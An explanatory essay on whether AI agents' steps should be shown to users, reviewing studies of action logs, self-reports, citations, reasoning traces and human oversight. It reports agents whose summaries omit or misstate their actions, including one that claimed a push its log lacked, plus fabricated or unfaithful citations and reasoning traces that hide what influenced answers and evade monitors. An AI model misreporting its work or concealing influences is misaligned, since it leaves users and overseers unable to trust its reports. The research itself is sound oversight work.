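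Hiding steps also creates security problems, because users can't stop an action they can't see. According to Anthropic's release notes for October 30, 2026, Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions no longer lets users approve a call they can't read in full, even if the window is just too short to show it. Anthropic evidently considers hidden text more dangerous than clutter in that situation.

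Other people's privacy is a better reason to limit who sees a log than to hide it from the user. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find a meeting time, and the agent opens a colleague's calendar and reads about a hospital appointment. The manager may already have had access to that calendar, but an auditor who later receives the log did not. The developer could remove the calendar's contents from the log and keep the record that the agent opened it. Anthropic released a similar kind of log entry the same day in October, for businesses that run Claude behind their own filters. It records which filter a request triggered, without the text that triggered it.

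Redaction may remove the text an auditor needs. If the agent confused two job applicants with the same name, an auditor won't find the mistake in a log that blanks out names.

### Sources, commissions and embarrassment

Companies are unlikely to announce the remaining reasons, so the evidence for them comes mostly from lawsuits, fine print and leaks.

A list of sources can be evidence against the company that publishes it. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, alleging that the company had obtained Reddit's posts through Google's search results without permission. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. With a complete public log, Reddit might not have needed the test. Copyright disputes can be very expensive. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026)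 reports that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, although that case concerned books the company had collected, not pages that an agent opens for a user.

A developer whose agent used a lawful source has much less to fear from disclosure, though it might still worry about the cost of fighting weak legal claims. That worry is a reason for clearer law on what agents may read, rather than for hiding an agent's steps. A publisher whose work shaped an answer has about as much right to know that as the user does.

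Commercial ties give a developer a reason to hide how its agent chose between shops. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each sale. OpenAI said in its announcement that the fee did not influence product results, but that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether they offered this form of checkout, along with price, availability and quality. The reason may be innocent, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient. But a shopper who saw every search and page still wouldn't learn which shops paid a fee. She needs a plain statement beside the recommendation of who pays the developer, and the usual objections about clutter and copying hardly apply to one sentence.

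Companies also hide things that would make them look bad. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Scientific American reported that developers found code that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, such as "this sucks", and to log that the user was being negative. They also found code that removes Anthropic's product names when the tool contributes to public software projects, so that a person appears to have written the work. Neither is necessarily sinister; a company might count angry users to find out which features are failing, for example. Users learned of both through the leak. An action log wouldn't have shown the scanning, because the surrounding program did it and the model made no tool call.

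Showing an agent's steps can embarrass its developer unfairly. One Claude Code user complained that the model often wrote confused, irrelevant reasoning and then did the right thing. A shopper who saw three clumsy searches might distrust a good recommendation, so a developer who expects that reaction has a reason to tidy the display. Experiments can test whether seeing more detail would make her judge the answer better or worse. But if the developer is hiding a commission or a banned source, disclosure would work as a deterrent because it would embarrass the developer.

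## Does what is shown match what the agent did?

Even an honest developer has to build the display from some record of the run, and some records are more reliable than others. A program could generate "Opened 6 pages" from the action log, which would be accurate but incomplete because it doesn't name the pages. The model's own summary, "I compared reviews and checked prices at the main shops", would mislead the shopper about the third shop. Three links under the answer would be real, but she might wrongly assume that those pages determined the recommendation. If an app showed the page count, the summary and the links in the same gray type, she couldn't tell which came from the log.

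### Self-reports compared with logs

The most detailed evidence on self-reports comes from programming. The 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain 355,942 tool calls, from developers using agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers measured how much of each log the agent's closing message covered:

1. A language model split the message into separate claims, such as "I updated the config file".
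2. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first tool call containing that name. A language model tried to match the claims that these rules couldn't place.
3. The researchers counted the tool calls that no claim matched. They call the share of such calls "omission".

As a formula:

omission = 1 − (tool calls that at least one claim matches ÷ all tool calls in the log)

In the vacuum run, for example, the agent's self-report contains two claims, that it compared reviews and that it checked prices. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich match each claim to at most one tool call. A more generous method would count every call that a claim could cover.

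| Tool call | One call per claim | Every call a claim could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Search for well-reviewed vacuums | | Yes |
| Open the first review | Yes | Yes |
| Open the second review | | Yes |
| Search for complaints | | |
| Open the forum thread | | |
| Search for prices | | Yes |
| Open the first shop's page | Yes | Yes |
| Open the second shop's page | | Yes |
| Search for the manufacturer | | |
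| Open the specifications | | |
| **Omission** | 1 − 2/10 = **0.8** | 1 − 6/10 = **0.4** |

The worst fault in this self-report is the phrase "the main shops", which neither figure reflects. The agent never opened the third shop's page, so the log has no call to that page that the report could have left out.

In the coding sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to about one tool call in eleven. Much of this is due to the matching rule, which matches each claim to at most one tool call. "I checked all 12 test files" would count as one match. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims, so omission for a report and session of those sizes could not fall below 0.93. The average is good evidence that reports are brief, but weak evidence that they leave out anything important.

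Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the closing report. They gave a language model only that report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading files or running commands. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of the log that the guesses covered. Someone who inferred two page openings from the vacuum report would be right both times but cover only two of the ten calls, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The average in the coding sessions was 0.20, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The test involved no human readers. It also asked only for types of action, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean the report revealed which files the agent opened.

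Omissions in the agent's report were only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove its code. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in the rest.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, so researchers can compare an agent's report with its plan as well as with the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits the file. If it then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

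Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with two scores. For "divergence", they find the longest series of planned steps that appears in the log in the planned order, then calculate the share of planned steps missing from it. In the example, two of three planned steps appear, so divergence is 0.33, close to the average of 0.36 in their data. "Repair" is the share of the report's steps that match the plan, in order, minus the share that match the log. Both reported steps match the plan and one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

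Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. The median repair score was zero, and the score was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. But repair scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. When agents departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. This pattern would be bad for users, who most need an accurate report when the agent has done something unexpected.

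However, the formulas guarantee part of that rise. Repair can be positive only if the agent has departed from its plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log. The researchers also reduced every step to one of six types, and most reports contained only a few claims. Some drift is plausible, but its size is uncertain and its cause can't be determined from the data.

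### The check that failed

Users probably care most whether the report is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35%. To test these judgments, they took 99 claims that the matching rules hadn't settled and checked them against the logs by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of these claims and the researchers accepted 36, with the same verdict on only 55. The kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

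The researchers therefore draw no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The hand check rejected 63 of the 99, but that doesn't give an overall rate either, because the sample left out the claims that were easiest to match and deliberately included each kind of verdict. Individual cases are still troubling. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of a project, but its log contained no push command.

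### Does the cited page exist?

Citations are easier to check than self-reports because each one points to something outside the agent. But the cited page may not exist, may not support the sentence, or may support it without having influenced the answer.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. The abstract gives the total as 53,090 links, although the counts for the individual models add up to about 23,000. Between 5% and 18% of each model's links didn't work. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed a link as invented if the archive had no copy. By that test, 3% to 13% of links were invented, though some of these may have led to real pages that the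 archive never saved.

"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links as a group, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But that group contained only two products, Google's at 13.3% and OpenAI's at 3.5%, so product design seems to matter more than report length.

Other audits have found fewer invented sources. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and classed 1% to 2% of the citations as invented. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research agents, about 35 of 4,863 cited identifiers (0.7%) were fabricated.

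This problem is also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, with GPT-5.1's falling from 16% to 0.6%.

### Does the page support the sentence?

Working links can make an answer look better supported than it is. *OpenBioRQ* argues that a real identifier attached to the wrong medical claim is worse than an obvious fake, because readers are more likely to trust it.

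*Cited but Not Verified* also applied its fact check to two models while varying how much they could search. When the limit rose from two tool calls to 150, the share of cited claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 90% of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so a user who clicked a few and skimmed them might not notice the decline.

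The researchers scored strictly, which may have lowered all the scores. They tested a link at the end of a passage against every uncited sentence before it, even if it was intended only for the last one, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. But these choices don't obviously explain why one model fell so much further than the other.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited public search tools and research agents. They used 303 questions, according to the Earth.com article *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Perplexity's deep research product had the highest rate of statements that none of an answer's listed sources supported, at 97.5%. That figure needs some caution because a language model judged support, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments on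 100 test cases.

Frequent citation isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but was third in accuracy, at 94%. GPT-5 cited sources second most often but was fifth in accuracy, at 85%. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship, but a rule that rewarded companies for the number of links they show could easily reward those with less accurate chatbots.

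In Amani and colleagues' data for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite. At least another 15% to 20% had no support in any page the researchers could trace, and those claims scored lowest for accuracy. A user with the full list of results could check many claims that she couldn't check from the citations. But even when a page supports a claim, the model may have got the claim elsewhere.

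### Did the page shape the answer?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. If the vacuum agent got the motor's power from its training and then linked to a specifications page that happened to list the same figure, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' answers came from the pages they had read. Suppose a model answers "1982" and the pages it read give that year. The researchers change the year to 2005 in every page and ask again. If the model still answers "1982" instead of "2005", it relied on memory rather than the pages. Across six fairly small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the rate fell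 from 13.3% to 8.5% for one model and from 8.2% to 4.6% for another.

The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for claims that came from the pages. An automated support checker did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Abbas and colleagues argue that checking support cannot solve this problem, because a model that answers from memory will choose a page that agrees with its answer. Their argument is convincing for ordinary use, where remembered facts and real pages often agree. In the experiment, though, the altered pages contradicted the remembered dates and the checker still failed to catch this, so the checker may just have been bad at dates.

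In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tried to change which source a model cited without changing its answer. In one case, a small open model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman TV episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the TV episode, although the Ledger article was still available.

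This trick moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three agents that other developers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly. The experiment could detect a difference of about seven points, so it doesn't rule out a smaller improvement.

An unfaithful citation for a simple fact may do little harm, since the user can still open the page and confirm the date. It matters more for a recommendation. If the shopper wrongly believes that an independent review decided the choice, she may trust the choice for the wrong reason. Both experiments used small models and mostly short factual questions, so their percentages may not apply to commercial research agents.

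### Do reasoning traces name the real influences?

A reasoning trace could help here if it included whatever affected the answer. Researchers test this by adding something likely to influence a model and checking whether it appears in the trace.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models hints about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the hint suggests the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the agent had just looked it up. The full test has 5,000 prompts with hints and 100 without.

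The researchers looked at answers that followed the user's preference and measured the share whose trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this share was lower when the hint came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share was also lower when models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it.

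A model could score badly on that measure while rarely following the hint at all, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often the whole problem occurs:

unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the hint and 40% of those have a trace that states the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the hint without a trace that states it. This rate was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

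Almost everything a shopping agent learns about vacuums comes through tools, so this finding weakens the case for auditing agents by reading their traces. But the test covered users' preferences, not reviews or advertisements, and the researchers wrote the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. They also used a strict standard for disclosure, under which a trace had to state a decision to follow the preference, not just mention it. With a second judging model, disclosure rates were higher but the gaps were the same.

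Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify tailored answers from eight of the models. Given the conversation, the answer and the trace, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the trace improved this by one or two percentage points when the hint was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the hint was in a tool result.

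Traces are more informative when the prompt tells the model outright what to do. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that one airline had been criticized over its labor practices. When the prompt instructed a model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, a monitoring model detected the influence in 60% to 94% of the cases where behavior changed. When the prompt only mentioned the detail in passing, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third and about the same in the fourth. The monitor had been told which detail to look for, unlike an ordinary reader. For the three Claude models, it received only summaries of the reasoning.

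This suggests that a system prompt instruction to favor certain shops would be more likely to appear in the trace than a stray complaint in a forum thread, though either could be missing.

The order of a trace can also mislead. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer to a reasoning problem, then compared that with when the written text reached the answer. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the text continued while the internal estimate barely changed. A shopper who watches an agent weigh two vacuums might be reading text the model wrote after settling on one. The estimate is indirect, though, and requires problems with a known answer, which choosing a vacuum doesn't have.

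### What a disclosure rule could rely on

The action log is the strongest basis for a disclosure rule because the program that runs the agent records each call as it happens. The log can also reveal what the answer leaves out, as with Grok 4's searches for its owner's views. But a rule would have to define a complete log as including at least every query, the results it returned, every page the agent requested and the text that reached the model.

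Without such a definition, even an empty log is ambiguous. Strauss and colleagues found no page visits in the logs for 24% of GPT-4o's answers and 34% of Gemini's, although both were in search mode. The models may have answered from memory, or the companies may have withheld part of the record. An auditor could test for missing entries by setting up web pages, sending the agent to them and comparing the visits the pages record with the agent's log.

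A rule could also require links to work and to support the sentences beside them, since outsiders can check both. It should not count a self-report or reasoning trace as proof of what an agent did or why, though either can help identify things to check. A plain label such as "written by the AI" would at least tell the shopper what she is reading.

Even a complete log wouldn't show which page changed the agent's choice, which facts came from its training or how it weighed price against quality. Sharma and Suchdev found that an agent's criteria can change without any detectable difference in its searches or sources.

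Finding out what drove an agent's choice requires an experiment. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures a source's influence by removing it and checking whether the answer or its citations change. This method can miss overlapping influences. Both reviews in the vacuum run recommended the same model, so removing either one might change nothing even if the agent relied on both. To test whether commissions affect the choice, an auditor could change which shop pays the developer, run the same request many times and check whether the agent favors whichever shop is paying. The auditor would need access to the agent and its settings, which a rule covering only records would not provide.

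## Do people catch more errors when they can see the steps?

An accurate action log helps the shopper only if she reads it, notices that the agent never opened the third shop's page and realizes that this matters. In experiments so far, people who could see an agent's steps still missed many of its errors. A clearer display made one group more confident in wrong answers but didn't help them find more errors. Displays that highlight a few of the agent's decisions look more promising, but they usually take effort to use.

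Most of these experiments compare one display with another, rather than comparing people who see the steps with people who see only the answer. They can suggest which displays work better, but not how well people would do without one.

### The pizza order

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. It shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and the user can take over the browser at any time.

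In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The people and the agent together got 16 of 31 tasks wrong, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

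In the pizza order that failed, the participant had decided to add garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully. Even a log written by the surrounding program could mislead someone this way, because it can correctly record a click on "add to cart" when the website fails to add the item. For the vacuum shopper, the shop's order confirmation is better evidence of what she bought than the agent's log.

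The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

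Most participants complained that the trace was long or repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it misses wrong answers that look normal, such as an estimated ticket price in place of a real one.

### Clearer displays, same errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were right.

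| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did worst with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the steps seemed reasonable. Reasonable steps are a poor test of an answer, because an agent can visit sensible pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them. The comparison is weak, though, since each display was used with a different set of three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. In contrast, Wu and colleagues' 20 users found more errors with a diagram of the agent's steps that they could edit. Diagrams may therefore help people catch errors when they have to work with them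 actively.

For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Outcome | Ordinary trace | With checklist and links | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
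| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. For confidence after a missed error, the difference of 1.18 points divided by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The minus sign on −0.65 means that people took less time with the new display.

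A large effect in a small study can still be a fluke. The 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For speed, that range runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so we can't conclude that the new display makes no difference. The interval for users' confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the missed errors as independent, although they all came from the same 12 people.

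People made 48 judgments with each display, and 35 were correct with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new one. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting answers that were right.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark. Participants therefore saw a self-report that looked like an independent inspection. One participant said the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct.

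Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have helped them equally with both displays and hidden a difference that would appear in ordinary use, when few people would redo the task. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that could also give people less reason to check.

### Checking without finding the mistake

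People can work hard at checking and still miss an error in front of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a mistake that the check didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

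The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes, or 39%. Of the 43 mistakes they missed, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The programmers had rarely given up on checking, as this breakdown of the 71 cases shows:

- In 65, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one.
- In 40, they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, instead of just rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.
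- In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the mistake.
- In 30, they recognized what the evidence meant, and they went on to fix 26 of those mistakes. They fixed the other two without a targeted check.

In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal the error, but a programmer could find it by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should bring the total to zero. The programmer would have to suspect a problem with refunds to think of that test, and seeing every line of the code doesn't guarantee that they will.

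The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and took heart and breathing measurements with a watch, but neither reliably showed whether someone was paying attention. Programmers who fixed a mistake spent more of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of that time presumably went on the repair. A company therefore can't assume that a user who clicks through an agent's steps is overseeing it, and eye tracking probably won't reveal whether they are.

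Feedback seems to have helped, though shoppers rarely get it. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence that a single success can restore misplaced trust.

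All the participants could see the code, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of hiding an agent's steps. But it suggests that users who see the steps still have to do the hardest part of checking themselves.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent can help people avoid harm even when they don't understand what went wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Participants did some tasks themselves and, for others, watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could skip ahead in a recording to signal that they disagreed with the agent's actions.

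People avoided the pre-ticked settings 33% of the time when working alone and 80% when overseeing the agent. With trick questions, avoidance rose from 45% to 82%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures, results improved in ten, tied at 100% in four and worsened in two. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% in one of those two, where websites forced visitors to register.

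Much of the improvement came from people rejecting the agent's work when it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Participants lost nothing by being this cautious, but a real shopper who avoids manipulation by abandoning her purchase at every surprise also goes without the vacuum she wanted.

Participants noticed less of what was on the page when overseeing the agent. They reported no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." In the vacuum run, someone watching the agent open the first two shops' pages might similarly never think about the third.

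The display also showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to guess. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product. An agent that favored shops paying commission could benefit from that assumption without saying anything false.

### Showing the choices nobody asked about

The aquarium calculation went wrong partly because the agent decided something the user had never thought to specify. A display can highlight such decisions so that people don't have to find them in a long trace. For the vacuum shopper, it might show that the agent assumed she has no pets.

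Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. They first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most said the traces were illegible. One, who had no idea what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it."

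The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user's request left open, along with ideas to explore. If someone asks for an app to organize a potluck, for example, the panel might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. The user can ask questions there without interrupting the agent's work.

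Sixteen people made short videos or simple web apps, once with the Sidecar panel and once without it. Six said the panel helped them notice decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One realized that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel, compared with 35% without it.

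With the panel, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Some suggestions looked too far ahead, and others were at the wrong level of detail. A designer with no programming background didn't want to hear about an algorithm, but would have liked to know where the agent got its fonts. Many participants also paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so they may have been less likely to notice anything the panel left out. Pu and colleagues didn't count errors in the finished work. The panel also combined several features, so it isn't clear how much the list of decisions contributed.

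*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether people rely too much on an agent's choices. Its 48 participants reviewed a data-analysis agent's work. Competent analysts can get different answers from the same data, for example because they exclude different unusual values. Participants gave their own estimate, saw either one analysis with an extreme result or several analyses based on different choices, and then estimated again.

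The researchers used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (agent's result − initial estimate)

Suppose someone expects a difference of 10%, the agent reports 30%, and the person's final estimate is 25%. The person moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the agent's answer, so the weight is 0.75. If 30% is an extreme result that other sound analyses don't support, the person moved too far.

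People who saw several analyses gave less weight to extreme results and ended up closer to the middle of the range. On their own, they rarely suggested specific alternatives to the agent's choices. Seeing the alternatives made the task feel more demanding, although a small part of the extra effort seemed to be useful thinking. Nine analyses brought little benefit beyond three, and three are easier to fit on a screen. However, experts had already approved the set of alternatives. A commercial agent would have to identify for itself which of its decisions mattered, and might leave out an important one.

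Extra information doesn't always add work. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 14 researchers review long runs by research agents, always with access to the full transcript. Participants reported a clearer view of the agent's decisions and a much lower workload when they also had Atlas, which showed a tree of the directions the agent had pursued, postponed or ruled out. The result probably differs from Sidecar's because Atlas spared people from searching hours of transcript, while Sidecar gave them something to think about when they might otherwise have been checking their phones.

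Ratings of clarity are weaker evidence than errors caught, because people can feel well informed and still be wrong. They can also misjudge their own part in the work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) showed ten people an analysis of which requirements they and the AI had each introduced in past conversations. Their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale.

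This evidence favors showing ordinary users a short list of consequential decisions rather than a full trace. The evidence is still thin, and none of these studies shows that such a list leads to fewer bad purchases or wrong diagnoses.

### How often people look

Experiment participants look at a display because a researcher has asked them to, but outside experiments people seldom open even the links in an AI answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary at the top of the page. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages.

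That figure covers only the first three sources, and on a phone Google might show none until the user asked for more. The researchers also collected the pages in April, after the searches took place, so a summary may have changed in the meantime. People may open more links in a research report on a diagnosis than in a quick search about the weather, because the report needs more checking. But the rate would have to be many times higher before most readers of AI answers were checking sources. Consumers in other markets often ignore disclosures too.

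People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and type of query, but that doesn't prove the summaries caused them. Many people may have stopped because they had what they needed. But people who never open a source can't check whether it supports the sentence beside it.

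Many programmers who use agents at work say they check what the agents did. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 74% said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, and 67% said they checked its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. 63% doubted that agents always did what they claimed.

The 107 people who answered more detailed questions said they wanted:

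- a lasting record or audit log (58%)
- finer control over what an agent may do or use (56%)
- more transparency about its activity (48%)
- a clearer view of what it has accessed (46%)

When Anthropic replaced file names with a count in Claude Code, users asked for something close to an audit log and a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's files showing where the agent had been and what it had seen. But only 26% of respondents said they currently watch which files an agent reads, and 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of its reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything and would ship the code if it worked.

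These answers may be consistent. People keep receipts they never expect to read in case they need to return something. An audit log can be useful in the same way after an agent deletes a file or buys the wrong vacuum, even if the user ignored it until then. We can't tell from the survey how many people would use one, because its participants were volunteers, recruited partly through online groups for people interested in agents, and people tend to overstate how carefully they check things.

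### What if only a few experts look?

A display may be useful even if few people read it. A few skilled users could find a fault and report it, and the developer could then fix it for everyone. If they were much better than other users at finding errors, the average results above would understate the value of showing steps.

There is some evidence that people with more expertise catch more errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who knows the subject is therefore likely to be more useful as a checker than someone who uses agents all day. For the vacuum recommendation, that might be a person who repairs vacuums.

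How much a few experts can help everyone else depends on whether the error recurs. If the same fault appears in every run, then:

chance that someone catches it = 1 − (1 − share who look × share of those who catch it)^runs

Suppose 1% of users look at the steps and 39% of those catch the fault. The chance that the user catches it in any one run is about 0.4%, but the chance that at least one person catches it over 1,000 runs is 98%. If the fault is as hard to spot as the worst one in the programming experiment, which people fixed 8% of the time, the chance over 1,000 runs is still about 55%. This is only an illustration, because the percentages come from very different settings and the calculation treats users as independent. It does explain how a handful of people could notice Grok 4 searching for its owner's views when nearly everyone else was reading only the answers.

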